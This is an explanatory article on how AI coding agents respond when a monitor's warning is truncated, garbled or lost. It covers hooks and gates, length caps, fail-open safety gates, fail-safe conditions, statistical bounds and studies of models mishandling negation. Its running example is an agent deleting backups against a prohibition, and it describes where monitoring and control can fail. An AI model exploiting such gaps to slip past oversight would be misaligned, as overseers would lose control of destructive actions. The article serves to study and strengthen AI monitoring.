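# How AI agents misread truncated, garbled or missing warnings from a monitor

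## What a monitor's advisory is and how it gets damaged

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Given a task, it takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats until the task is complete. An agent's mistakes can destroy data or spend money, so the people who deploy one often add a monitor, which is a separate program, model or person that watches the agent and can send it messages. An advisory is a message from the monitor that gives a warning or restriction in ordinary language. The agent should heed it, but the advisory itself does not block any action.

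Software may cut an advisory short, change a word in it or lose it entirely, and the agent then acts on whatever is left. When machines exchange only a few fixed codes, engineers can check the possible faults one by one. A sentence can be damaged in too many ways for that, so finding out how an agent responds to a damaged one mostly takes experiments.

Take an agent that is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one, a job that engineers call a migration. Disk space is running out, and the largest files in sight are backups of the old database, which are the company's only way back if the new copy turns out to be faulty. The monitor sends this advisory:

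> Do not delete the backups until the migration has been verified.

### How an advisory reaches the agent

A monitor's advisory becomes part of the language model's context window, the text the model can refer to while it writes, because the model has no separate input for warnings. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares this window to a "working memory". The model handles the text as tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, so the 64-character backup advisory is roughly 18 tokens long. Anthropic puts the limit for its flagship models at a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the warning shares that space with the user's instructions, the files the agent has read and the agent's earlier replies.

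Monitors differ in when they add their text. The monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) intervenes after the agent has reasoned about its next action but before that action runs. Fixed algorithms check the record of the agent's steps for signs of drift, and if they find any, the monitor gets corrective advice from a separate advisor component. *AgentTether* (2026) can insert a warning after a tool has run but before the agent sees the result, so that the warning can inform the agent's next decision. If the agent attempts an unexpected destructive operation, the warning names the kind of action or the constraint at issue but omits the exact values the system expected. The agent then continues, though even an undamaged warning of this kind leaves it something to work out.

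### Advisories and gates

A gate is ordinary code that allows or blocks an action regardless of what the agent has understood. Claude Code supports both advisories and gates through hooks, small programs that a user attaches to fixed points in the agent's loop, such as just before every tool call. A hook can deliver an advisory by returning text, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code wraps in a reminder and inserts into the conversation at the point where the hook ran. The model reads it on the next request. A hook that runs before a tool call can also act as a gate by returning the decision "deny" or exiting with code 2, which makes Claude Code refuse to run the call.

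In the backup example, an agent given the advisory must recognise that clearing a folder named "nightly_old" counts as deleting backups, and must decide whether a matching row count amounts to verification. With a gate, the agent makes neither judgment, because a script compares the command with a list of protected folders and blocks it. But somebody has to write that list beforehand and store "verified" somewhere as a yes or no that the script can read.

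Many systems mix the two. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) check each proposed tool call and either pass it, block it, or return corrective feedback so the agent can try again. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

An advisory can also fail when it is intact. Anthropic tells hook authors to write factual statements ("The deployment target is production") and to avoid text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation. Such text can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of treating it as context. The backup advisory is phrased as a command, so an agent may not always obey it even when it is undamaged. A fair test of a damaged advisory therefore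 compares the agent's response with the same agent's response to the undamaged version.

### Truncation, garbling and omission

Truncation is the loss of a message's beginning, its end or some of its fields. Without its first two words, the backup advisory reads "delete the backups until the migration has been verified". The English is awkward, but the sentence is now an instruction to do what the full advisory forbids.

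Garbling alters characters, words or values. Changing one word can produce "Do not delete the backups until the migration has been started." The sentence looks normal, but because the migration has already started, it permits deleting the backups immediately.

Omission means that none of the message arrives. The agent sees nothing after its last tool result, just as it would if the monitor had no objection.

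*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer classification, based on 31 communication standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies. It separates where a disturbance starts, such as a network link, from what the receiving agent sees, which it divides into seven families of fault. Three correspond closely to omission, garbling and truncation: a message that never arrives, one that reads normally but has changed its meaning, and one that is unreadable or incomplete. The other four cover messages that arrive late, arrive twice, are out of order or out of date, or break an agreed format. The paper also explains that free text is a special case because structured protocols have explicit means of detecting many errors, whereas an agent may still be able to process a damaged sentence without difficulty.

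For a single irreversible act, a late warning amounts to a missing one. If a warning about the backups arrives a minute after the agent deletes them, it is useful only for the incident report. Some monitors inspect the agent's work in parallel to avoid slowing it down. *Cadence* (2026) points out that the agent keeps executing during the inspection, so a severe error can become unrecoverable before the inspection ends.

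Researchers produce the same faults on purpose to study them, a method known as fault injection. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can shorten, suppress or delay a message before one agent sends it to another. The software can also make a tool time out or return malformed output.

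### Where the damage comes from

The programs that handle an advisory's text above the network are more likely to damage it than a bad connection is, and several of them do so by design. Zhou and colleagues ran 3,600 executions with faults in the lower layers of communication, and 36% of them showed no recorded symptom where the agent received its messages. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text in those runs. Networks have long used checksums and retransmission to guard against this kind of error. Delays did reach the agents, as late messages or timeouts.

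Length caps are the best-documented way an advisory gets damaged. When a command succeeds in Claude Code, the agent receives up to roughly 30,000 characters of its output, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. If the output is longer, the agent gets the path of a saved file and a short preview from the start. When a command fails, the cap is about 10,000 characters, and the agent gets an excerpt from the start and end of longer output, with no file path. Anthropic caps text from hooks at 10,000 characters. Past that, the agent gets a file path and a preview of at most the first 2,000 characters, but no instruction to open the file. A sample configuration for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stores 12,000 tokens per tool output.

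A cap of this size won't truncate a 64-character sentence sent on its own, but it can remove a warning that is part of a longer output. If the backup advisory is the last line of a 40,000-character migration log, the preview omits it, and the agent sees it only on opening the file. If the command failed, the truncated output keeps the last line but loses a warning in the middle. Some truncation is marked. For example, when Claude Code returns only the first page of a long file, it includes a notice to the model that the view is partial.

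Summarising can damage an advisory after the agent has read it. As the context window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step known as context compaction. It then reloads the main project instructions, but not the rules that apply only to certain folders, because those are in the message history. Anthropic warns that compaction "summarizes them away with everything else". An advisory that a hook inserted halfway through a session is also in the conversation, so whether it survives presumably depends on what the summary keeps.

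An advisory can be lost when a monitor runs too slowly and times out. In Claude Code, a hook that checks each user prompt has 30 seconds to finish by default. If it takes longer, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output, and sends the prompt to the model without the context the hook would have added.

Encoding errors arise when two programs store characters differently. Anthropic reports that before version 2.1.214 of Claude Code, characters outside the basic English set could turn into question marks when PowerShell, a Windows command shell, passed text to another program. The backup advisory would have come through intact, but a Japanese translation of it would have become a row of question marks, and "don't" with a curly apostrophe would have become "don?t".

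The sender can also crash. If a hook's script is missing, breaks down or prints invalid output, Claude Code by default carries on with the action on most events. An exit code of 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix, does not normally block anything either. Users can reverse this default by setting the hook's "onFailure" option to "block". Anthropic also recommends watching a new policy hook on its first run, because a hook with a mistyped path never runs.

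That last cause affects gates as much as advisories. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines a safety gate in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The gate uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. It returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty, if the code cannot parse the reply or if the request fails. Five of its six return paths allow the call. Two later guards would block the call on an error, but neither fires because the gate has already turned every error into an ordinary approval.

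### Ranking responses by caution

To judge whether a fault made matters worse, one needs an order of responses. For the backups, from least to most cautious, it might run like this:

1. Proceed: delete the backups as planned.
2. Proceed with a safeguard, such as keeping the most recent backup and deleting the others.
3. Check first: look for proof of verification or ask the monitor to repeat itself, and delete nothing in the meantime.
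4. Hold the one action: leave the backups alone until someone gives clear permission, and continue with other work.
5. Stop all work until a person replies.

The intact advisory calls for at least the third response. A channel is fail-safe if no fault in it leaves the agent less restricted than the intended message would have. If truncation removes the end of the advisory and leaves "Do not delete the backups," the agent is more restricted than it would be under the full advisory, which only wastes disk space. If the first two words are lost instead, the agent is less restricted. One such fault means the channel is not fail-safe, even if all its other faults are harmless.

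When a message never arrives, the effect depends on the agent's default. If the agent may delete files unless someone objects, a lost objection lets the deletion go ahead. If it must wait for approval, a lost approval keeps it waiting. Claude Code has both arrangements. A permission prompt stays open while the user is away. An ordinary multiple-choice question does too by default, but users can set a time limit, after which the question closes and Claude proceeds on its own judgment.

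The order above ranks restriction, which is not quite the same as safety. In robotics, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that no response is always safe, because an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching something. It may be better to move to whatever state carries the least risk for that task. Similarly, a software agent that halts halfway through a migration could leave some new orders in one database and some in the other. And if the damaged advisory had read "Disconnect the old database now, it is leaking records", an agent that stopped to wait for clarification would let the leak continue. "More cautious" is therefore a reasonable stand-in for "safer" when the advisory forbids something, as the one about the backups does, but a poor one when it demands prompt action.

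### What experiments damage in place of advisories

No published experiment appears to have damaged a monitor's warnings and then measured whether the agent moved up or down such a ranking. Researchers have mostly worked with related kinds of message: tool results, rules a user set earlier, and records of what somebody has authorised. These are informative because the same model has to interpret them as text in its context window, and the same software can damage them on the way. Claude Code also shortens overlong hook messages and overlong results from successful commands in the same way, replacing each with a file path and a preview.

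The comparison is imperfect because a model may give a monitor's message more weight than a line in a log, or less if the message looks like an injected command. Zhou and colleagues also recorded whether the task succeeded, which can miss harm, since an agent that deletes the backups too early may still finish its migration. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) comes closer to the case of a missing monitor, because its experiments made a protection service fail and tracked the loss of protection separately from task completion. The agents still completed the task in 78% of the cases in which security had dropped after the fault.

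## Why fixed codes can be checked case by case and free text cannot

Until someone tests damaged warnings in an experiment, an engineer might try to list every way a warning can go wrong, work out what the agent would do in each case, and fix the bad cases before deployment. This list fits on half a page for a monitor that sends one of four fixed codes, but nobody can complete it for a monitor that writes sentences. The number of ways to damage a single sentence is the smaller part of the reason.

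### The condition to check

Let m be the message the monitor sends. A fault f turns it into some other text, f(m), which may be empty. The context c is everything else that bears on the agent's decision, such as its task, the files it has read and the free disk space. Write π(m, c) for the agent's response to m in context c. With responses ranked by caution as before, the channel is fail-safe if, for every m, f and c:

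> π(f(m), c) is at least as cautious as π(m, c).

The condition does not rule out errors in the other direction. An agent that never acts satisfies it, so a fail-safe channel is not necessarily useful.

To check the condition case by case, a tester needs complete lists of the messages, faults and contexts, and the agent has to respond to each case the same way every time. Language models usually draw their output at random from a probability distribution, so the same text in the same context can lead an agent to delete the backups in one run and ask the user a question in the next. The tester then has to compare probabilities, for instance by testing whether a fault makes the agent more likely to delete the backups.

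### Four codes, twenty faults

Suppose the monitor can send only PROCEED, CAUTION, HOLD or STOP, in order of increasing restriction, and the receiving program has a fixed rule for each. A fault can change a code into any of the other three, lose it, or make it unreadable. Across the four codes, that gives 12 substitutions, four losses and four unreadable messages, for a total of 20 cases.

| Code sent | Substitutions that loosen the restriction | Substitutions that tighten it |
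|---|---|---|
| PROCEED | none | CAUTION, HOLD, STOP |
| CAUTION | PROCEED | HOLD, STOP |
| HOLD | PROCEED, CAUTION | STOP |
| STOP | PROCEED, CAUTION, HOLD | none |

Six of the 12 substitutions loosen the restriction, so this channel is not fail-safe even though an engineer can check every case. The other eight cases, four lost messages and four unreadable ones, depend on the receiving program's default. If the program treats both kinds as PROCEED, three of each also loosen the restriction, for a total of 12 bad cases out of 20. If it treats both as STOP, the total stays at six. But a program can treat silence as STOP only if messages are due at known times, so the monitor would have to send PROCEED at regular intervals instead of sending nothing when it finds no problem.

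To eliminate the remaining six cases, the designer has to prevent a damaged code from being read as a different valid one, usually with a checksum. *Verifying Programs with Unreliable Channels* (Abdulla and Jonsson, 1996) uses this to simplify its model, treating corruption as loss if some mechanism detects and discards corrupted messages. All 20 cases then depend on what the program does when no valid code arrives.

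A working channel carries a stream of codes, and faults can affect any number of them, so the number of possible situations is now infinite. Abdulla and Jonsson proved that an algorithm can still decide whether such a system can ever reach a forbidden state. Their proof assumes that the programs have finitely many states, there are finitely many different messages, and the channel may lose messages but keeps the rest in order. The algorithm searches backwards from the forbidden states towards the starting one. It skips a situation if it has already examined a simpler one, meaning the same state with some messages removed from the queues, and a theorem about strings guarantees that it eventually runs out of new situations. Their worked example is a protocol whose messages reduce to 0 and 1.

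Suresh and Yoshida (2025), in *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems*, also cover corruption and reordering. In their example, a fault changes "data" into "end", so the receiver acknowledges the end of a transmission while the sender is still sending. An algorithm can still decide whether the system can reach a bad state, but its worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Suresh and Yoshida therefore look for narrower classes of protocol that are practical to check, because even with fixed codes, checking can take too long unless the protocol is simple.

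### Eleven words

The backup advisory, "Do not delete the backups until the migration has been verified", has 11 words. Software that cuts off the end of the sentence can leave 12 prefixes, counting the empty one and the whole sentence. Software that can cut at both ends can leave 66 non-empty contiguous fragments. If any combination of words can go missing, 2,048 subsets are possible.

Cutting words from the end of the advisory usually makes it stricter or leaves it visibly unfinished. But the first eight words, "Do not delete the backups until the migration", read as a complete sentence. An agent that has already started the migration could take them to mean that the ban is over.

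Cuts to the beginning are worse because they can remove "not". Seven of the 66 fragments start with "delete the backups". Of the 2,048 subsets, 256 (one in eight) keep "delete" and "backups" but lose "not", although many of these are too broken for an agent to take as an instruction.

The same fault can also have opposite effects on two sentences that mean the same thing. The monitor might have written:

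> Deletion of the backups is approved only after the migration has been verified.

If a length cap keeps only the first six words, the original advisory becomes "Do not delete the backups until", which is stricter than the full sentence. The alternative becomes "Deletion of the backups is approved", which grants permission without the condition. If the first two words are lost, the original becomes an instruction to delete. The alternative becomes "the backups is approved only after the migration has been verified", which is ungrammatical but keeps the condition. So nobody can class losing the end of a message as a safe fault without knowing the wording. A writer who knew which software would cut the message could choose the better sentence. For example, Claude Code's preview of a long successful output keeps only the beginning, which favours putting the prohibition first.

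A more capable model would not solve this problem. "Deletion of the backups is approved" could be the complete message the monitor intended, or what is left of a conditional one. If both arrive as the same text in the same context, the agent cannot tell them apart. If it deletes the backups in both cases, the channel is not fail-safe. If it deletes them in neither, the monitor can no longer use those words to give approval. Fixed codes have the same weakness when a fault turns STOP into PROCEED. Both codes and free text need something extra that distinguishes a whole message from a damaged one.

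### Why the list has no practical end

A tester could run an agent on all 12 prefixes of the short backup advisory in an afternoon, and on all 2,048 subsets with more time. But each extra word doubles the number of subsets, so a 40-word advisory has about 1.1 trillion. Altered words add more cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 550,000 ways to change one word of the backup advisory and 137 billion ways to change two.

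Context is the bigger difficulty. A program looks up the rule for a code regardless of the rest of the situation, but an agent interprets a sentence in light of everything else in its context window. An agent that receives the truncated warning "Do not delete the backups until the migration" could wait if its log shows that the migration hasn't started, but delete the backups if the log shows a migration in progress. Zhou and colleagues sorted communication faults and their effects into 29 categories, so the kinds can be listed, but the damage from any one kind depended on the task. In one arrangement of agents, messages with altered content led to failure in 99.6% of runs on online-shopping tasks and 3.1% on software-repair tasks. For messages with missing content, the figures were 53.0% and 100%. These rates measure task failure rather than caution, but how cautiously agents act probably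 depends on the setting too.

A monitor that is itself a language model also writes a newly worded advisory for each situation, so checking every truncation of one advisory does not cover the truncations of the next.

No theorem rules out checking free text case by case, but no computer could finish the job. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from token sequences of fixed length, over a finite vocabulary, to probabilities for the next token. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and in principle someone could list them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings as long as the backup advisory, which is roughly 18 tokens, and 10^5,000,000 that would fill a window of a million tokens.

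The number of possible outputs grows in the same way. Nazeri and colleagues describe a model's possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. If the vocabulary has |V| tokens and the reply is L tokens long, the tree has |V|^L endpoints. The exact probability of a harmful reply is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful endpoints, and nobody can compute that sum directly for replies of practical length.

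A tester can closely estimate the probability that a reply passes a check without visiting every endpoint. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always extends the most probable unfinished reply first and passes each finished reply to an automatic checker. The unexplored probability is the gap between the guaranteed lower and upper bounds. One prompt takes about two minutes, and 300 prompts took under 25 minutes with 32 running at once. At that rate, a tester could process all 2,048 subsets of the backup advisory, in one context, in under three hours.

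That is a serious but narrow exception to the claim that text is uncheckable. Wadhwa and colleagues capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens, and they note that the search grows very rapidly with length. An agent may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it acts, then act many times. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which only the developer or a user of an open-weight model has. On a test of insecure code, it reached no verdict on 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts, depending on the model.

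For models that reason before answering, the same researchers sampled the reasoning and calculated bounds only for the answer that followed. Even when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing it in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. So a tester can't assume that an agent's action will match its reasoning about a damaged advisory.

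### Restricting what the monitor may write

A designer can restrict the wording by requiring, for example, that every advisory follow the template "Do not delete X until Y has been verified.", with X and Y taken from short fixed lists. A parser, ordinary code that accepts only text of an agreed form, checks each message before the agent sees it. The 11 incomplete prefixes all fail because they lack the template's ending. Of the 2,048 subsets, only the intact sentence passes.

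The parser treats any message that isn't one of the fixed codes as "unreadable". The designer can pick a cautious response for that single case, such as deleting nothing and asking the monitor to repeat the message. The agent then never has to interpret a fragment, so the tester doesn't have to guess how it would.

The parser cannot catch two kinds of fault. A fault could swap one listed item for another, so that the advisory protects the logs and leaves the backups exposed, which is the same substitution problem as with the four codes. And if the message never arrives, the parser has nothing to check. Fixed codes need checksums and expiry times for the same reasons, and the template is in effect a fixed code that people can read. With a template, the monitor cannot warn about anything the template's author did not foresee, and unforeseen trouble is a large part of the reason for having a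 monitor that writes sentences. The parser also does not determine how the agent acts on an intact advisory, so the condition holds only as far as the fallback is at least as cautious as the agent's response to an intact advisory.

### What 300 clean trials prove

A tester who keeps free text can sample cases instead of listing them all. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language-model systems, does this because there are too many possible prompts to test them all. The tester specifies a probability distribution over inputs, draws independent examples from it, and counts how often the system behaves as required.

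Suppose a tester draws 300 damaged advisories and the agent never responds less cautiously than it should. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% that chance is 4.9%. More exactly, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no violations is 5%:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the formula for that purpose. Drug-safety specialists use a shortcut called the "rule of 3", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives as three divided by the number of patients, or 1% for 300 patients. The two-sided interval that Nazeri and colleagues use is a little wider and gives 1.2%.

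A 1% limit on the error rate is weak protection against an irreversible act. An agent with an error rate just below that would mishandle about ten of every 1,000 damaged advisories. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without an error.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which computes such bounds for agents choosing between tools, ties each one to "a declared distribution" for this reason. If all 300 trials cut the end off advisories that begin "Do not", they provide no evidence about advisories that begin "Deletion of the backups is approved". Averages can also hide a fault that always causes harm. If a fault reverses the advisory every time but makes up only one in 500 test cases, there is about a 55% chance that 300 trials will miss it. That fault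 might be common in deployment, since a length cap cuts similar messages at the same place every time.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that language models were more likely to adapt to a changed task as more of the prompt disappeared, but often mishandled a change to a single pivotal word. A test set full of badly mangled advisories could therefore make an agent look safer than it is, so a tester would want plenty of cases in which the damaged sentence still looks normal.

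Wadhwa and colleagues combine sampling with guaranteed bounds. They paired ordinary requests with hostile system prompts, sampled 300 pairs for each task, and computed bounds on the replies to each pair. In a privacy test, they concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of such pairs gave the model more than a 10% chance of revealing a real email address. The bound for each pair is proven, but the 42% depends on which pairs they chose to include.

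### Certificates for deleted words

Some researchers have tried to prove how a model behaves under every possible deletion at once. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is the closest work to the one-sided condition above. Its model judged whether one sentence, the hypothesis, followed from another, the premise. The researchers wanted to verify that deleting any combination of words from the premise would never make the model more confident in its original answer. For a fifth of the examples in a standard test set, they could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence.

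Welbl and colleagues covered all the deletions at once by calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take under any deletion. If the highest possible final confidence is no greater than the original, the rule holds for every subset of the words. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the model, whereas trying every subset of L words could take up to 2^L runs. The calculated ranges are wider than they need to be, so the method fails to verify some examples that do obey the rule. With ordinary training, the model answered correctly and verifiably obeyed the rule on 2.8% of examples. Training aimed at the rule raised this to 18.4%.

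For sentences of up to 12 tokens, the researchers could also try every subset by brute force. The specially trained model reached 20.7% this way and 19.3% with the ranges, so most of the failures on short sentences were real. The model was small, and the researchers described scaling such methods to large models as an open problem.

The rule from Welbl and colleagues also fails to protect prohibitions. Suppose a model reads the full backup advisory as "deletion forbidden", but switches to "deletion allowed" when "Do not" is missing. Its confidence in "forbidden" has fallen, which the rule permits but a fail-safe channel must prevent. The rule does suit approvals, where losing words should never make the model more confident that it may go ahead. Welbl and colleagues deliberately kept the rule weak because deleting a word such as "not" can change the right answer.

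A second family of methods, randomised smoothing, certifies that a classifier's label stays the same when a few words change. The program makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes words at random from each, classifies every copy and takes a vote. Two texts that differ by a few words produce many identical copies, so their votes cannot differ by much. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses one deletion rate for all texts. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of longer texts and increases the average number of edits it can certify by over 50%. *Text-CRS* (2023) has a certificate for word deletion alone, and it covers more deletions when the text is short.

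According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), if the program deletes each word with probability p, then changing r words can move a label's share of the vote by at most 1 − p^r. With two labels, "forbidden" and "allowed", even a unanimous vote guarantees the result against one changed word only if p is above one half. But then more than half of the copies of the backup advisory would lose the word "not". For "forbidden" to win, the classifier would have to give that label to many copies that contain no prohibition.

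This matters less for the tasks Huang and colleagues tested, such as spotting spam and rating reviews, where texts averaged 134 to 270 words and the evidence was spread throughout. They acknowledge that counting edits only approximates similarity of meaning. The approximation is poor for advisories, because changing "verified" to "started" takes one edit. A certificate that covers that edit forces the classifier to treat both versions alike, even when the monitor originally sent "started".

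*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses a different method that avoids the voting. In its best configuration for sorting news articles by topic, the method verified 38.8% of articles against one edit but only 13.9% against two. All of these certificates cover classifiers that assign a single label to a text, not agents that read a damaged warning, reason about it and take a series of actions.

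### The claim that survives

Engineers can check codes, and they can also check some text. They can run an agent on every truncation of a fixed sentence in a fixed context, and if the replies are short, they can put guaranteed limits on the probability of each outcome. But when the monitor words its advisories freely and the context is open, nobody can currently prove that an agent is never less restricted than it should be. The best available substitute for a proof is a low measured rate of violations on a stated set of tests.

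Fixed codes allow the full proof if the receiving program is simple and its designer has dealt with the six dangerous substitutions and chosen a cautious default for when no code arrives. For free text, experiments are needed to measure how often a damaged advisory leads to a harmful action, especially because models sometimes mishandle "not" even in intact sentences.

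## Tests of whether models act on "not"

When an agent deletes backups after a monitor told it not to, the word "not" may have been lost in transmission, so that the agent correctly read a message that now meant the opposite of what the monitor wrote. Alternatively, the word may have arrived and the model failed to apply it.

| | "Not" arrives | "Not" goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model applies "not" | The backups stay | The agent obeys the reversed message and deletes them |
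| Model does not apply "not" | The agent deletes them | The agent deletes them |

A more reliable channel would keep "not" from getting lost, but it wouldn't help if the model ignores the word after receiving it.

The fail-safe condition detects only a missing "not". An agent that ignores "not" deletes the backups whether or not the advisory is damaged, so the damage makes nothing worse and the channel passes the test. A tester therefore has to check first how the agent responds to an intact prohibition. Research on negation deals almost entirely with intact wording, and much of it uses questions and judgments rather than instructions.

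### Questions with "not" in them

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions that differ only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a good answer to the second. The questions came from six existing test sets covering facts, logic puzzles and images, and a program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" using fixed grammatical rules. A language model then rejected 17% of the pairs, mostly because "never" had changed the meaning, leaving 105,048 pairs.

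The researchers counted only cases where a model had answered the plain question correctly. In 37% to 71% of those cases, depending on the model, it gave the same answer to the negated question. The rate was 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem is not limited to small models that people run on their own machines, though neither of these two is its maker's strongest model.

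Larger models now seem to handle negation better than smaller ones. In the 2026 benchmark, Google's Gemma 3 repeated its answer in 61% of cases at 4 billion parameters, 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) had found that larger models were less sensitive to negation.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied by model. They also tended to favour one answer to negated questions of a given kind, such as "Paris" for a capital. When that was the answer they had to avoid, they changed it less often in 42 of 44 combinations of model and test set.

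These percentages are a poor estimate of how often an agent would ignore a prohibition. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer as if it weren't there. "Do not delete the backups" is ordinary English with an obvious purpose, so a model is probably less likely to treat its "not" as a mistake.

### How a model can register "not" and still get the answer wrong

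Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined the internals of six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two possible next words, one correct with the "not" and the other correct without it. Guessing would be right half the time. The models gave the correct word the higher score in 92% to 97% of cases without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of cases with one.

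Yet adding the negation shifted the odds in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs. For instance, a model might favour "frog" over "mammal" by 50 to 1 without the "not" and by 3 to 1 with it, so it still answers "frog" even though the "not" had a large effect.

The researchers traced much of the failure to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. In the middle and later layers, attention promoted words that often occur near "amphibian", with or without a preceding "not". Switching off attention from the most effective layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%, so these shortcuts explain only part of the failure.

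Yoon and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the correction itself. In their account, a negation makes the model retrieve "Madrid" less strongly, while boosting cities in general and one or two in particular. The model does not use the fact that Madrid is the capital to rule it out, so it can still give a strongly supported answer despite the negation. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, one attention component that helps retrieve the answer cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. When the researchers doubled the effect of the negation on 256 selected neurons, the model stopped repeating itself in 41% of the failed cases.

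On either account, the model registers the word "not", but the word's effect may be too small to prevent the forbidden action. An agent could then follow an advisory in one situation but violate it in another where the forbidden action is the more obvious next step.

Training can strengthen the effect. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter model to make a larger correction the more confident it was of the original answer. It then changed its answer in 97% of cases on the test set used for training, up from 58%, and in 85% on the other five, up from 47%. Its average score on general tests barely changed. Direct preference optimization, a standard training method, made it change nearly every answer, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city.

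### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, tested moral judgments rather than facts. They asked 16 models to agree or disagree with a proposal in each of 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Some prompts proposed that he should rob the store and others that he should not. Two more wordings tied the robbery to saving his daughter.

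The researchers counted agreement with "should rob" and disagreement with "should not rob" as endorsing the robbery. A model with a steady opinion would endorse the action equally often under both wordings. The pooled results for all 14 dilemmas were:

| Models | Endorsement under "should" | Endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
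| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The first version's title and abstract presented this as evidence that models turn prohibitions into permissions. The abstract stated that many models "interpret negated instructions as affirmations". The revised version claims much less, for two reasons.

The models gave an opinion on whether somebody else should act, in cases chosen because reasonable people disagree. Nobody told the models themselves not to act. Elkins and Chun now state that they did not test compliance with operational instructions, such as a prohibition in a system prompt, and that any link between the models' opinions and such compliance is a hypothesis for later work.

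The agree-or-disagree measure also overstates endorsement. Trained annotators read 198 responses, including the models' reasoning, with extra weight on the negated wordings. The measure had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, but the annotators found that 39 of them were not, and in 25 of those 39 the reasoning opposed the action. By the annotators' coding, genuine endorsement was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", so it did not rise under simple negation.

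In the raw answers, the four small models, each with 4 billion parameters or fewer, disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, but they also disagreed with "should" 76% of the time. This suggests that "not" made little difference to their choice, so we can learn little from these answers about whether they favoured robbery.

A consistent model's rates of agreement with the two proposals should add up to 100%. For the small models they added up to 46%, for the US models 92% and for the Chinese models 116%. The larger models were therefore much closer to consistent on average, but they did badly in some cases. On the robbery dilemma, the US models' measured endorsement rose from 40% to 98% when "not" was added.

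The test probably made the models look worse than they would as agents, because they had to answer "agree" or "disagree" before writing any reasoning, whereas an agent often reasons before it acts. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 varied by 20 percentage points across the four wordings, compared with 47 for the non-reasoning version.

### Instructions not to use a word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested actual prohibitions, though of words rather than actions. He asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, and told it not to use the word that fitted best. A typical prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". He drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in total.

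He also measured how likely the model was to use the word when nobody had forbidden it. If P is that probability, the chance of a violation roughly follows the curve

> 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P))

This gives about 5% when the word was unlikely anyway and 45% when it was almost certain. The observed rates were close, at 5% for prompts with P below 0.2 and 44% for those with P of 0.8 or more. Individual prompts were scattered widely around the curve, so it predicts averages much better than single cases.

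For the prompts with P of 0.8 or more, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when it worked and by 0.19 when it failed. Some of that gap follows from the definition of failure, since the word has to stay likely to appear. Even when it failed, the prohibition had usually lowered the probability, but not by enough, much as in the studies of questions.

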